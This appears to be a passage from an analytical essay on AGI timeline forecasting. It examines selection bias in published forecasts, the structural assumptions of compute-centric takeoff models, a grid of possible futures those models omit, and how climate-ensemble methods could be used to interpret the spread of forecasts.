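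According to 80,000 Hours, superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a 25% chance of AGI by about 2047. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters who had studied AI much more closely, gave the same chance by about 2029. Samotsvety's members may have known more, or people who already thought AI was important may have been more likely to join. ChatGPT also came out between the two exercises, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to who took part. Most recent forecasts underestimated the speed of AI progress, so a group selected for expecting fast progress may have been more accurate than a representative one.

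Surveys allow a better test of disclosure, because people can answer a researcher's question without having a striking claim or a strong motive to speak. Respondents are usually anonymous, and most decide whether to take part before they see the questions. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people. One survey's median was 2 years earlier than the statements, and three were 7, 11 and 23 years later. The other three medians fell within the range of the comparable statements. AI Impacts concluded that publication bias makes the median public statement less than a decade too early.

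It called the comparison rough and non-rigorous, and one flaw probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. A person who expects AI in 2020 but is discussing 2060 may say only that it will exist by 2060, and the dataset then records 2060. The recorded dates for some public statements are therefore later than the speakers expect. The comparison also can't detect bias caused by optimists being more likely to enter the field, because a survey of AI researchers samples those same optimists.

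### How selection shifts an average

Let x be the date a person expects and π the chance that this date gets through every filter into a review. With many people, the average published date is the mean of xπ divided by the mean of π. The mean of xπ equals the mean of x times the mean of π, plus their covariance, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. Therefore

published mean − overall mean = Cov(x, π) / mean(π)

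Survey statisticians use the same relation for people who don't respond. *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) cites Jelke Bethlehem's 1988 work for it.

Suppose three groups of equal size expect AGI in 2030, 2045 and 2070, and their forecasts have a 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 chance of being published. The mean of all the forecasts is 2048.3. The published mean differs from it by the covariance between date and chance of publication, about −3.28, divided by the mean chance of publication, one third. This makes the published mean 2038.5, which is 9.8 years earlier. The median moves further, from 2045 to 2030, because 60% of the published forecasts come from the group that expects AGI in 2030.

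The effects of the six filters multiply. If each favours 2030 over 2070 by only 1.35 to one, the earliest group has a combined advantage of about six to one over the latest.

The bias depends on the relative chances of publication, so it stays at 9.8 years if the chances are 1.8%, 0.9% and 0.3%. The connection between date and publication would then be very hard to notice. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) sets out a version of the formula that Meng published in 2018:

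bias = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the number of people, n is the number whose dates get published, σ is the standard deviation of everyone's dates, and ρ is the correlation between a person's date and whether it gets published. ρ is −0.42 with the original chances of publication and only −0.06 with the much lower ones, a value most people would dismiss as negligible. Nobody can estimate ρ from the published dates alone, and collecting more dates in the same way doesn't remove the bias.

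Weighting each published date by 1/π, as pollsters do with known response rates, would restore the mean of 2048.3, but nobody knows π for volunteered forecasts. Bethlehem similarly argues that self-selected web surveys cannot replace probability samples in official statistics because the theory of probability sampling doesn't apply to them. *How accurate are self-selection web surveys?* (2008) examined two standard corrections, reweighting and comparison with a better survey, and found that neither is guaranteed to work.

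Even a perfect correction for a bias towards early dates could make the review's average less accurate if the whole population's average opinion is too late.

### Filters that work in other directions

Fear of seeming extreme probably discourages people from publishing very early or very late forecasts, much as climate modellers dislike being the outlier. In the example, suppose people who expect AGI in 2030 fear ridicule, so their chance of publication falls from 0.6 to 0.1. The published mean is then 2047, close to the true mean of 2048.3. But 60% of the published forecasts are for 2045, although only a third of the people expect AGI then. Filtering out both early and late forecasts can therefore leave the average almost unbiased while making opinion look much more uniform than it is.

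Some published dates may also have been later than private ones. If MacAskill's impression was right, people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's published report forecast.

The forecasts that AI companies use internally may be the most important ones missing from the published set. 80,000 Hours says company leaders have the best view of the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. It also notes that they are selected for optimism about AI. Their public statements may differ from the forecasts their companies plan with. A company could hide an early date to avoid alerting rivals and regulators, or a late one to avoid discouraging investors, and outsiders don't know which is more common. Reweighting the published forecasts can't correct for this, because if a certain kind of forecast has no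 chance of publication, there are no examples of it to give more weight.

Surveys have their own filter, because most people don't respond. Grace and colleagues received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses in 2023, a rate of 15%. A low response rate is not in itself a sign of bias. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) explains that bias also depends on how much the people who respond differ from those who don't, and cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between non-response rates and bias. This agrees with the formula, in which the covariance is zero if everybody has the same chance of responding, however low that chance is.

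Grace and colleagues tried to keep the covariance small. They paid respondents $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. They recorded answers of "never" as 100 million years so that those respondents still counted. They also used public information to compare 369 people who responded with 589 who didn't. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as average to respond. Most of the characteristics they examined had no statistically significant relation to the dates people gave.

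Region was an exception. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others, and people in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond. If these two groups largely overlap, correcting for the lower response rate would move the average forecast date a little less than a year earlier.

Demographic checks can miss a difference in interest between people who answer a survey and people who don't. The National Research Council describes surveys that overestimated how many Americans do volunteer work, because volunteers are also more willing to answer surveys. Volunteers were more willing even within demographic groups, so the usual adjustments could not correct the error. People who expect AGI soon might also be more willing to answer questions about it, whatever their age or employer. Only 7.6% of Grace and colleagues' respondents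 had thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. That limits how far enthusiasts could have moved the average, but nobody knows the percentage among people who didn't respond.

In a discussion of *2022 AI expert survey results*, a reader asked whether the MIRI logo on the previous survey had affected who took part. The reply was that there seemed to be no data on selection bias and no good way to measure it. One method the National Research Council lists is to survey a random sample of non-respondents. This is expensive because enough people who ignored the original survey have to answer the new one.

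The last filter is admission to a review, which depends on the reviewer's rules. For its 2023 review, Epoch AI chose forecasts that were explained in some detail and easy to summarise as probabilities. It therefore left out Kokotajlo's forecast, which was less fully explained, and David Roodman's influential *Modelling the Human Trajectory*, which contains no explicit forecast. Such a rule does not obviously bias the selection towards earlier or later dates, because it excludes people who give early dates with little documentation as well as sceptics who think the question is too vague for a number.

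The rule can also change the forecasts that pass it. Karnofsky had forecast a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. To fill in the other years, Epoch AI fitted a curve to the last two figures and ignored the one for 2036. Its table lists his forecast as 24% by 2030, which is technically consistent with "more than 10%" by 2036, but few readers would have guessed it from his own words. Epoch AI warned that the curve would probably miss important aspects of his beliefs.

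### Testing for selective reporting

Researchers in medicine and economics can sometimes detect missing results from the pattern of the published ones. *Selective Reporting and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2015) applied this idea to simulated model results, apparently for the first time. The paper draws on 101 studies with 809 estimates of the social cost of carbon, which is the economic damage from emitting one more ton of it.

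Their test relies on precision. Precise estimates should lie close to the true value and imprecise ones should scatter widely on both sides, so a plot of estimates against precision looks like a funnel. If researchers or journals hold back low estimates, part of one side is missing, and the imprecise estimates that remain are too high on average. Havranek and colleagues measured this by fitting

estimate = corrected mean + β × standard error + random error

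β should be zero if nobody reports selectively, and close to 2 if researchers report only estimates whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The simplest version of the test gave 1.7, and four others gave values from 1.2 to 2.5. The testable estimates had a mean of $411 a ton, which fell to between zero and $134 after correction for selective reporting. Selective reporting seemed stronger in peer-reviewed studies than in unpublished ones.

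The result could have causes other than selective publication. Some models cannot produce a negative cost, so low estimates may be missing because of the models' design. When Havranek and colleagues excluded the best-known family of such models, the pattern still appeared in four of five tests. Models with higher central estimates may also have wider intervals because they multiply the same uncertain factors by larger numbers. Controlling for the upper half of each interval hardly changed the main results, but it may not fully remove this effect. Havranek and colleagues also noted that publication bias could instead favor low estimates, which were so rare that a careful study reporting one might be easier to publish.

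Few AI forecasts would allow such a test. Even among the carbon estimates, only 267 of the 809 came with a measure of uncertainty, and people who make public statements about AGI often give just a year. When forecasters give an interval, it usually expresses their own doubt. Two forecasters with different assumptions may be confident of dates as far apart as around 2028 and around 2060, so the most precise forecasts may not cluster and there may be no funnel to examine.

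The width of an interval also depends on its median, because a later median leaves more years in which AGI could arrive before it. Forecasts with later medians will therefore tend to have wider intervals even if everybody publishes. In the test, this pattern would look like a sign that people were holding back early dates, the opposite of the bias AI Impacts expected.

Forecasts from people who volunteer a date can be compared with those from similar people who answer a survey without standard errors, but only if both groups forecast the same event at about the same time. AI Impacts' 2015 comparison controlled for very few differences in event or timing.

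## Possibilities that published forecasts leave out

A forecast can be missing from a review because the forecaster kept it private or because nobody has built a model that could produce it. The second kind of gap is easier to study, because modellers publish their equations and anyone can check which futures the equations allow.

### What the main models assume

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) models how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to automate all of them. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how AI automation would change the economy. The AI Futures Project's model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) and partly revised in 2026, forecasts when AI will automate AI research and how fast AI will improve after that.

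These models differ in purpose, and people sometimes quote their dates without the assumptions they depend on. For example, the AI Futures Project reports that *GATE*'s median settings give AGI in 2034, but Epoch AI presents *GATE*'s results as conditional on the user's assumptions, not as its own forecasts.

In all three models, progress comes from "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation used to train an AI system with the quality of its algorithms. Davidson calculates it for the largest training run as

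effective compute = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute counts algorithms that are twice as good the same as twice as much computation. Davidson's best guess was that, with the algorithms of 2020, a training run of 10^32 operations would produce AI that could perform 20% of cognitive tasks, and a run of 10^36 would produce AI that could perform all of them. In his framework, AGI comes from improving and scaling up current approaches to machine learning, without new paradigms. *GATE* also assumes that more effective compute lets AI perform more complex tasks. The AI Futures Project estimates how much effective compute is needed to automate coding by extrapolating time horizons, AI companies' revenue, and the speed-up that AI gives programmers.

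None of the three models treats training data as a separate constraint. Davidson and *GATE* leave it out, and the AI Futures Project assumes it improves in step with algorithms. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the stock of good human-written public text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Synthetic data may make up for the shortage, but none of the models can show what happens if it doesn't.

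Davidson and *GATE* also treat capability as a single quantity. In both models, effective compute alone determines the share of tasks AI can do. The AI Futures Project tracks two abilities, coding and "research taste" (skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments). It then converts ability at AI research into general ability using a method it calls very rough.

In all the models, AI speeds up its own development, but in different ways. In Davidson's, AI takes over a growing share of the tasks in software and hardware research. With his best-guess inputs, going from 20% to 100% automation takes about 12 years if only human investment drives it, and about five years if AI helps. In *GATE*, automation makes the economy larger, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research. Depending on the inputs, the AI Futures Project's simulations range from reaching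 superintelligence within months of fully automating AI research to an "intelligence explosion" that stalls until more computing power is available.

None of the three models simulates a war or financial panic that interrupts AI development. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out Davidson's model mathematically, with the supply of labour following a path set outside the model. Investment accelerates when people "wake up" to AI's potential, which Davidson assumes will happen once AI can automate about 6% of tasks. He calls his assumptions about investment "hacky". In *GATE*, an imaginary planner invests to maximise the value of people's consumption over time, and such a planner has no reason to panic. The model includes regulation only if users imitate it by capping the size of training runs. The AI Futures Project's model allows growth in computing power and staff to slow, but its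 published dates assume that nobody deliberately holds AI back.

### An outcome that no setting can produce

*GATE* is simple enough to show what a model's structure rules out. It numbers all labour tasks from 0 to 1 in order of complexity. If C is the effective compute behind the best AI, the share of tasks that AI can automate is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

Here f₀ is the share of tasks AI can already automate, C₀ is the level at which further automation begins, and T is the level at which AI can automate every task. If f₀ is 10%, C₀ is 10^32 and T is 10^36, then AI at 10^34 can automate 55% of tasks. Lowering C₀ to 10^28 raises this to 77.5%.

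Suppose that proving a difficult theorem is task 0.9 and keeping a company's accounts for a year is task 0.5. AI can do a task when f is at least as large as the task's number, so an AI that can prove the theorem can always keep the accounts. Running the model many times with different values of f₀, C₀ and T could give dates spread over a century, but no run would produce an AI that can prove the theorem but can't keep the accounts.

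*GATE* notes that a user could substitute any other function linking compute to automation. But any function of compute alone would keep the tasks in the same order. To change the order, a modeller would have to add a second dimension, such as a separate scale for tasks that need long-term memory. The paper acknowledges this sort of limit, distinguishing uncertain parameters from structural simplifications and warning that trying other parameter values "cannot fully address" the simplifications.

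Parameter values can approximate some of the outcomes that a model's structure excludes. Davidson's model cannot represent the discovery that current methods cannot lead to AGI, but the compute needed for AGI can be set so high that nobody reaches it. In at least 10% of his 10,000 simulations, AI still could not automate all cognitive tasks by 2100. For someone who only wants a date, "never with these methods" and "after 2100" are much the same, but they differ if a new approach is found in the meantime, because progress could then jump. Davidson accounted for this possibility outside the model. He put the chance of a large jump around human level at about 6%, and mostly for this reason he raised his probability of a transition lasting less than a year by about ten percentage points.

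An outcome that a model excludes can also be unimportant. In the AI Futures Project's model, the curve for automated coding levels off at 105%, so AI passes 100% at some finite level of ability. Thomas Kwa built a simpler version for METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), with eight parameters instead of 33. His curve levels off at 100%, so AI never automates all of AI research, whatever the parameter values. The median simulation still reaches 99% in 2032. If people do only the remaining 1% and automated tasks take almost no time, the same amount of human labour gets 100 times as much work done. Few decisions would depend on whether the last 1% is ever automated.

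### Sixteen kinds of future

To see which exclusions matter more, one can cross four two-way choices about how AI develops, which gives 16 cells:

- Methods: improving and scaling today's methods is enough for AGI, or AGI needs an approach that nobody has developed yet.
- Shape: AI improves broadly until it reaches a general threshold where it can do almost all cognitive work, or progress is uneven and some important abilities lag many years behind others.
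- Feedback: AI's help with AI research at least doubles the pace of progress (strong), or bottlenecks keep the effect smaller (weak).
- Interruption: development continues without major outside interference, or war, regulation or a loss of finance stops or sharply cuts it for at least a year.

Most of the prominent work is in one cell, where existing methods lead to a general threshold with strong feedback and no interruption. This cell contains Davidson's best-guess simulation, Kwa's model, most of the AI Futures Project's work, and *AI 2027*, which Sarma and colleagues call the most detailed public statement of the view that scaling leads to AGI. One of the two endings of *AI 2027* includes a deliberate slowdown, but only for some months. *GATE* could be in this cell or in the neighbouring one with weak feedback, depending on how productive the user assumes research to be. Biological anchors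 and the simplest time-horizon extrapolation are in the weak-feedback cell, because neither includes a speed-up in progress as AI improves.

At least one quantitative model includes uneven progress. *Modeling AI* (2024) describes how AI is represented in International Futures, a global simulation run at the University of Denver. The simulation has separate scores for computer vision, machine learning, language processing, networked devices, robotics and reasoning. Each score grows at its own rate, and general AI becomes available when all six approach 10. The growth rates appear to come from past trends, which would put the model in the cell for existing methods, weak feedback and no interruption.

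In the best-known essay on gradual change, *AI as Normal Technology*, and its follow-ups, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that any capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. In slides of the same name about the essay, Narayanan separates the invention of methods from innovation in products and their diffusion to users, and stresses the gap between a model and a useful product. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written with some of the people behind *AI 2027*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual, year-on-year economic improvement. Their co-authors expect progress to accelerate rapidly around the time AI automates AI research.

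This places Narayanan and Kapoor under uneven progress and weak feedback, with no major interruption. They take up two cells because their argument is mainly about what happens after a method is invented, so it applies to both existing methods and a new approach. The placement is approximate because they deny sudden *impacts*, which still allows a fairly sudden gain in ability. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the slow diffusion and the "speed limits" on AI progress that their essay proposes.

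Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks AGI needs a new approach. As Sarma and colleagues describe his position, language models that predict text piece by piece cannot reach human level because they have no model of the world, are not grounded in the senses and cannot plan. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, would learn abstract representations by observing the world. In 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a long tail of later dates. He probably belongs with the general threshold, since he speaks of reaching human level. Classifying his view as weak feedback is a guess, based on the gradual improvement that Sarma and colleagues associate with the more optimistic people who share it.

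Someone could also expect both a new approach and strong feedback. Kokotajlo comes close to this in the AI Futures Project's 2025 post. He considers it plausible that current systems lack the ability to keep learning after training and to learn from little data. But he doubts that AI needs either ability to accelerate AI research, and he expects new paradigms to follow soon after the acceleration. He argues this in a few sentences and doesn't model it. His argument also shows that relying on existing methods and expecting a new approach aren't mutually exclusive, because existing methods might be enough to find the approach that AGI needs.

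Almost no published forecasts fall in the half of the grid with interruptions. *GATE*'s cap on training runs could represent regulation, with either strong or weak feedback. The AI Futures Project changed its model in 2026 partly to estimate the effects of policies that reduce available computing power. Its *AI 2027* team has also run tabletop exercises in which China sometimes invades Taiwan and, in a few cases, a world war breaks out. None of these is a published forecast of AGI in a world where development stops for a year or more. *Modelling AI's macroeconomic impact* (Santaniello and Moroz, 2026) includes a "cautionary tale" in which firms borrow heavily to bet on AI, but that scenario concerns the economy and gives no date for AI's abilities.

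| | Strong feedback, no interruption | Weak feedback, no interruption | Strong feedback, interruption | Weak feedback, interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods, general threshold | Several detailed models | Several detailed models | Usable models, no forecast | Usable models, no forecast |
| Existing methods, uneven progress | Nothing | One model and one essay | Nothing | Nothing |
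| New approach, general threshold | A brief argument | Essays | Nothing | Nothing |
| New approach, uneven progress | Nothing | One essay | Nothing | Nothing |

Three of the 16 cells contain quantitative models with published results, and another three contain essays or brief arguments. Researchers could explore two more with existing models. The remaining eight are empty, though a wider search might find work that fits some.

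One empty cell combines existing methods, uneven progress and strong feedback, without interruption. Here, AI transforms AI research but remains unreliable at other cognitive work. Davidson's model comes closest, because in it AI automates research somewhat earlier than the rest of the economy. But both kinds of task depend on the same quantity, so the rest of the economy can't lag for long while that quantity grows quickly.

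### Comparison with RAND's archetypes

Sarma and colleagues' three archetypes leave less of the grid empty. "Scaling maximalists" expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, which puts them in the crowded cell. Among the "paradigm shift advocates", who think AGI needs new ideas, the more optimistic expect it in the 2030s or 2040s, which puts them in LeCun's part of the grid. The more sceptical expect it in the 2050s or later, but they can't be placed in a definite cell because they consider it premature to ask how fast AI would improve afterwards.

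"Economic skeptics" don't fit the grid well because it has no choice for how quickly people adopt AI. They may expect AGI early or late, but they think regulation, the cost of reorganising companies, and public opposition will delay its economic effects. Adding a choice for adoption speed would give 32 cells and would represent Narayanan and Kapoor better, since slow adoption is central to their argument. Slow adoption affects forecasts of when AGI will exist mainly by leaving companies with less revenue to spend on the next system.

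The archetypes also leave out some combinations of answers to the questions that Sarma and colleagues use to explain them. The questions are whether scaling is sufficient (two answers), whether AI would spread through the economy quickly or slowly (two), and whether AI's abilities would then improve gradually, improve rapidly or run into persistent bottlenecks (three). These answers can be combined in 12 ways, but the table has four positions. For example, no position combines the need for a new approach with rapid improvement afterwards, or sufficient scaling with a bottleneck that holds superintelligence back for a decade.

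No archetype centres on an interruption either. Sarma and colleagues mention pauses and moratoriums as things that could slow economic transformation. In their summary, they cite a crisis over Taiwan as an example of an unlikely event that defence planners prepare for anyway, and they recommend preparing for AGI in the same way. They don't present the crisis there as something that could delay AGI, although Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

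Unlike the grid, the archetypes are meant to sort the views that experts hold, and Sarma and colleagues say that individuals may mix them. A plausible future will have no archetype if no prominent expert argues for it. The archetypes are useful for understanding a disagreement, but a planner who tests a policy against all three has tested it only against futures that somebody advocates.

### Whether the empty cells are plausible

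Some of the eight empty cells may not be serious omissions, because crossing four choices can produce combinations that are close to impossible. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, for example, researchers will probably use it to improve whatever abilities lag behind. A future with strong feedback and uneven progress might then last only a year or two before it turned into one with a general threshold. This is a reasonable argument for spending less effort on those cells, unless the lagging abilities need something that faster research can't supply quickly, such as years of data from the physical world.

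Interruptions are harder to dismiss in this way. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 3% chance each year of an interruption serious enough to delay AGI. The chance of at least one is then 9% over three years and 26% over ten. If a model that ignores interruptions gives a 50% chance of AGI within ten years, the corrected chance is between 37% and 50%, provided that interruptions are independent of AI progress. The lower figure would apply if AGI could arrive only at the end of the ten years and every interruption pushed it past that point. The correction matters much less for a forecast of AGI in 2028 than for one of AGI in 2045.

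Interruptions may not be independent of AI progress. If existing methods stopped improving, investors would have good reason to withdraw, so the field could easily lose funding just when it needed a new approach. Very rapid progress, on the other hand, could provoke governments. The *AI 2027* team considers major government intervention unlikely before someone builds an automated research engineer, but expects governments to consider extreme moves afterwards. The invasions and wars in its exercises show that participants could imagine a path to such events, but how often they occur in a game is not an estimate of how likely they are.

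### What judgement already covers

Forecasters can account for war even if the models they consult omit it. Someone who answers an unconditional question on Metaculus can lower the probability of early dates because of war, regulation or a stock market crash without modelling any of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 20% chance that AGI would not arrive before 2100, which could cover many kinds of failure. On this view, the gaps in the grid are possibilities that the models omit but the combined judgement of surveys and crowds already includes.

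The objection is partly right, but it applies much better to some forecasts than to others. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so their survey excludes the eight interrupted cells. Davidson adjusted his results for delays in developing and deploying AI, and lengthened the expected transition by about 30%, but did not adjust for an unusually large effort to slow AI down. The AI Futures Project's published dates are also conditional.

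Modellers do adjust their forecasts for possible mistakes. In December 2025, Lifland's model gave a median of late 2030 for AI that could fully automate coding. Because of possible data shortages and flaws he couldn't identify, he moved the median to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. By November 2026, he and his colleagues thought that an even more capable AI, the superhuman AI researcher, would probably arrive in 2027. By that later view, his adjustment had moved the date in the wrong direction. Unmodelled factors can make AI arrive earlier as well as later, so a forecaster who adjusts for them still has to guess which effect is larger.

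Judgement also depends on the models it is supposed to correct. Kokotajlo noted in the same post that his intuitions suggested earlier dates than the model. He decided his intuitions were probably wrong and mostly followed the model, then moved its dates back by a year. That may have been sensible, but the model's omissions could carry over into his personal forecast.

Even when a forecast's total probability is well judged, it doesn't show how much each possibility contributes. Two forecasters might each give a 20% chance that AGI won't arrive this century, one because of the risk of war and the other because deep learning might not lead to AGI. Their forecasts look identical, but news of a peace treaty should change only the first. A government deciding whether to stockpile chips can't tell from either number how likely it is to need them.

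### Making the charge specific

Every finite set of forecasts leaves something out, so "your forecasts are missing possibilities" is always true and usually useless. A critic can make the complaint specific enough to assess by answering four questions:

1. Which observable events would make up the missing possibility?
2. Which models exclude it by their structure, and which merely give it a low probability?
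3. What present evidence makes it plausible?
4. How much would including it change a forecast or a decision?

"AI may surprise us" fails the first question because it doesn't name a specific event. A complaint about uneven progress can be made specific enough. For example, AI might match the best human researchers in mathematics and AI research but, five years later, still be unable to learn a new office job over several months. Davidson's model and *GATE* exclude this outcome because in each, one quantity determines everything AI can do, but International Futures does not exclude it.

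There is also evidence that an AI system can be strong in some abilities and weak in others. Sarma and colleagues cite a framework by Hendrycks and others that scores AI in ten areas of human cognition. GPT-5 scored 57% overall in 2025, with a severe deficit in long-term memory. They also cite an experiment in which consultants with access to GPT-4 did better work on tasks within its abilities and substantially worse work on a task outside them. Both results concern older systems, so they show that large gaps have existed but not how long such gaps will last.

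Modeling AI progress as a single quantity could raise a forecast substantially. Suppose AGI requires AI to reach human level in all ten areas, and each area has a 90% chance of doing so by 2035. If the areas always advance together, as they do in a one-quantity model, the chance of AGI by 2035 is 90%, the highest it can be. If they advance independently, it is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The true figure is probably somewhere between, because the same computing power and methods improve many abilities at once.

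The claim that AGI needs a new approach is also specific enough to assess, though it will take longer to settle. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching what happens when a single training run costs $10 billion or more. Both sides expect scores on familiar tests to keep rising, but they disagree about whether the improvement will extend to new kinds of problem, reasoning about causes, and long tasks with many steps. If it does, leaving out the alternative will have done little harm to forecasting models that assume existing methods are sufficient.

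Modellers can also name the exceptions to a forecast before a critic asks about them. In his note for METR, Kwa expects every sensible model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it down. He defines a wall as three things happening together: growth in computing power and human labour slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and AI companies find no new way to spend resources usefully. Someone who disagrees with him can put a probability on each part.

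## What the spread of forecasts means

Someone who collects AGI forecasts ranging from 2030 to 2050 has to decide what that range implies. Climate scientists have interpreted the spread of their models in four ways: as a source of probabilities, a minimum estimate of the uncertainty, a guide to where the truth will probably fall, and a list of possibilities. Each interpretation assumes a different relationship between the models and the truth, and applying them to the same AGI dates can lead to opposite decisions.

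### Counting the members

The simplest interpretation treats the share of forecasts that predict an event as the event's probability. If 6 of 20 forecasts put AGI before 2035, the probability of that is 30%. This works if the ensemble is reliable, meaning that events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time over many cases. *An estimate of the reliability of climate model trends* (van Oldenborgh and Doblas-Reyes, 2011) states that an ensemble must be reliable to be treated as a probability distribution.

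The best argument for counting is that decision-makers need probabilities. Räisänen and Palmer (2001) argued in *A probability and decision-model analysis of a multi-model ensemble of climate change* that scientists should state climate projections as probabilities, because models are uncertain and the climate also varies chaotically on its own. They showed how probabilities counted from their models could be used in a decision. In the standard version, a protective measure costs C and prevents a loss L if some event happens, so it is worth taking if the event's probability is greater than C/L. If the measure costs a tenth of the loss, a planner needs to know whether the probability is above 10%, which a range of outcomes doesn't show.

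Räisänen and Palmer also tested their probabilities by cross-validation, treating each model in turn as the real climate and using the others to predict it. Tebaldi and Knutti report that the predictions were better for temperature than for rainfall, and better around the time carbon dioxide doubled than earlier, when the signal was weaker. But cross-validation compares models only with one another, so it can't detect an error they all share.

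Counting also works badly with few members. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) points out that a small ensemble can give unreliable probabilities even when its members are consistent with the truth. With two forecasts, for example, the only possible probabilities are 0%, 50% and 100%.

### The range as a minimum

A more cautious reader ignores the counts and uses only the earliest and latest dates, as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty. Tebaldi and Knutti read the range of climate models this way because the models did not include high climate sensitivities that other evidence supported. Stainforth and colleagues call the range "a lower bound on the maximum range of uncertainty". Across 408 versions of one climate model, they found that doubling carbon dioxide changed winter rainfall around the Mediterranean by −28% to +20%. They expected further experiments to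 widen this range, and considered its ends the only meaningful part of the distribution.

One of their reasons is that the counts depend on arbitrary choices. Some climate models have a parameter for how fast ice falls through clouds. A modeller could equally well use its inverse, how long the ice stays there, and get identical simulations. But values spread evenly over one parameter are spread unevenly over the other, so the two choices give different distributions of results.

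The same thing happens with time horizons. Suppose the doubling time could be anywhere from 4 to 12 months, or equivalently, that there could be between one and three doublings a year. If a modeller spreads the runs evenly over the doubling time, 25% of them will have a doubling time under six months. If the modeller spreads them evenly over the number of doublings per year, 50% will. The earliest and latest dates are the same either way, but the share of runs in which AGI arrives before a given year can differ by a factor of two, even though the modeller has the same information in both cases.

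This interpretation assumes that every member of the ensemble is plausible. A forecast based on an arithmetic mistake widens the range without adding information about the future, and the climate models that ran too hot had a similar effect. Stainforth and colleagues would therefore exclude a simulation if its result comes mainly from a process that the model, by design, can't represent.

The minimum also applies only to the width of the uncertainty, not its location. Yokohata, Annan and colleagues (2011), in *Reliability of multi-model and structurally different single-model ensembles*, compare ensembles that each vary the parameters of one model. Climate sensitivity ranged from about 4 to 10°C in variants of a Japanese model and from about 2 to 3°C in variants of an American one. These ranges don't overlap, so at least one must exclude the true value. A forecaster who varies the parameters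 of a single AI forecasting model could likewise get a range of dates whose width is a fair minimum for the uncertainty but which excludes the year AGI arrives.

### The truth as one more draw

The third interpretation treats the truth as if it came from the same distribution as the members. Annan and Hargreaves (2011), in *Understanding and Interpreting Climate Model Ensembles*, write this as

mᵢ = M + eᵢ and T = M + e_T

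where mᵢ is the result of model i, T is the truth, M is the centre of the distribution, and all the errors have the same spread. M represents what modellers believe on average, which may be wrong. If their disagreement is about as large as their actual mistakes, the truth will be about as far from the centre as a typical model is.

This assumption makes it possible to calculate how often the truth will fall outside the range. Put the n members and the truth in order, and suppose there are no ties. Nothing distinguishes the truth from the other n values, so it is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 positions. The chance that it is the lowest is 1/(n + 1), and the chance that it is the highest is the same. The chance that it lies outside the members' range is therefore

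2/(n + 1)

If the outcome and the forecasts are independent draws from the same distribution, whatever its shape, the outcome has a 20% chance of falling outside the range of a nine-member ensemble. It takes 19 members to bring that chance down to 10%, and 39 to bring it down to 5%.

If the true date is equally likely to fall at any position in the ranking of n forecasts, it has a k/(n + 1) chance of falling before the k-th earliest. With nine forecasts, this gives a 10% chance that AGI will arrive before the earliest date, whereas counting the forecasts that fall before that date gives no chance. The difference disappears as the number of forecasts grows, so people who count the members of a large ensemble to estimate a probability are relying on this assumption, whether or not they state it.

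Copying breaks the symmetry between the truth and the forecasts. Suppose nine published dates consist of three original forecasts and two near-copies of each. If the truth is like another draw alongside the three originals, it has a 2/4, or 50%, chance of lying outside their range, and the six copies don't change that chance.

#### Rank histograms

Unlike the other interpretations, this one can be checked directly where observations exist. In *Reliability of the CMIP3 ensemble*, Annan and Hargreaves (2010) checked it for the models in CMIP's third phase using a rank histogram, a standard tool from weather forecasting. This method ranks the observed value among the models' values at each point on a map, then counts how often each rank occurs across the whole map.

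If the observations behave like one more model, every rank is about equally common and the histogram is flat. If the models are too similar, the observations fall too often at the lowest and highest ranks, and the histogram is U-shaped. If the models differ too much, the observations fall too often in the middle ranks, and the histogram is dome-shaped. A sloped histogram means the models are too high or too low on average.

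Annan and Hargreaves examined surface temperature, rainfall and sea-level pressure, and found that the models were a fairly good sample, with modest biases and a spread that was, if anything, slightly too wide. This went against the common complaint that volunteered climate models agree too closely. Yokohata and colleagues extended the test to radiation and clouds, which affect how much the climate warms, and again found that ensembles of different models were broadly reliable. Ensembles made by varying one model were less reliable, and some were too narrow for variables such as sea-level pressure.

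Modellers tune their models to the present climate, so a good match to it could partly reflect that tuning. Hargreaves, Paul and colleagues (2011), in *Are paleoclimate model ensembles consistent with the MARGO data synthesis?*, instead compared models with sea temperatures from the last ice age, 21,000 years ago, which other researchers had reconstructed from fossils and chemical traces. Two volunteered ensembles, of nine and ten different models, were consistent with these reconstructions. A designed ensemble of 40 variants of a single model did less well, presumably because its members all shared one structure.

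A flat histogram is necessary for reliability but doesn't prove it. Hargreaves and colleagues explain that pooling regions can produce a flat histogram even when the models are too warm in one region and too cold in another. This may partly explain why Palmer and colleagues, who tested each place separately, found that the share of models matched the observed frequency over less than a fifth of the globe.

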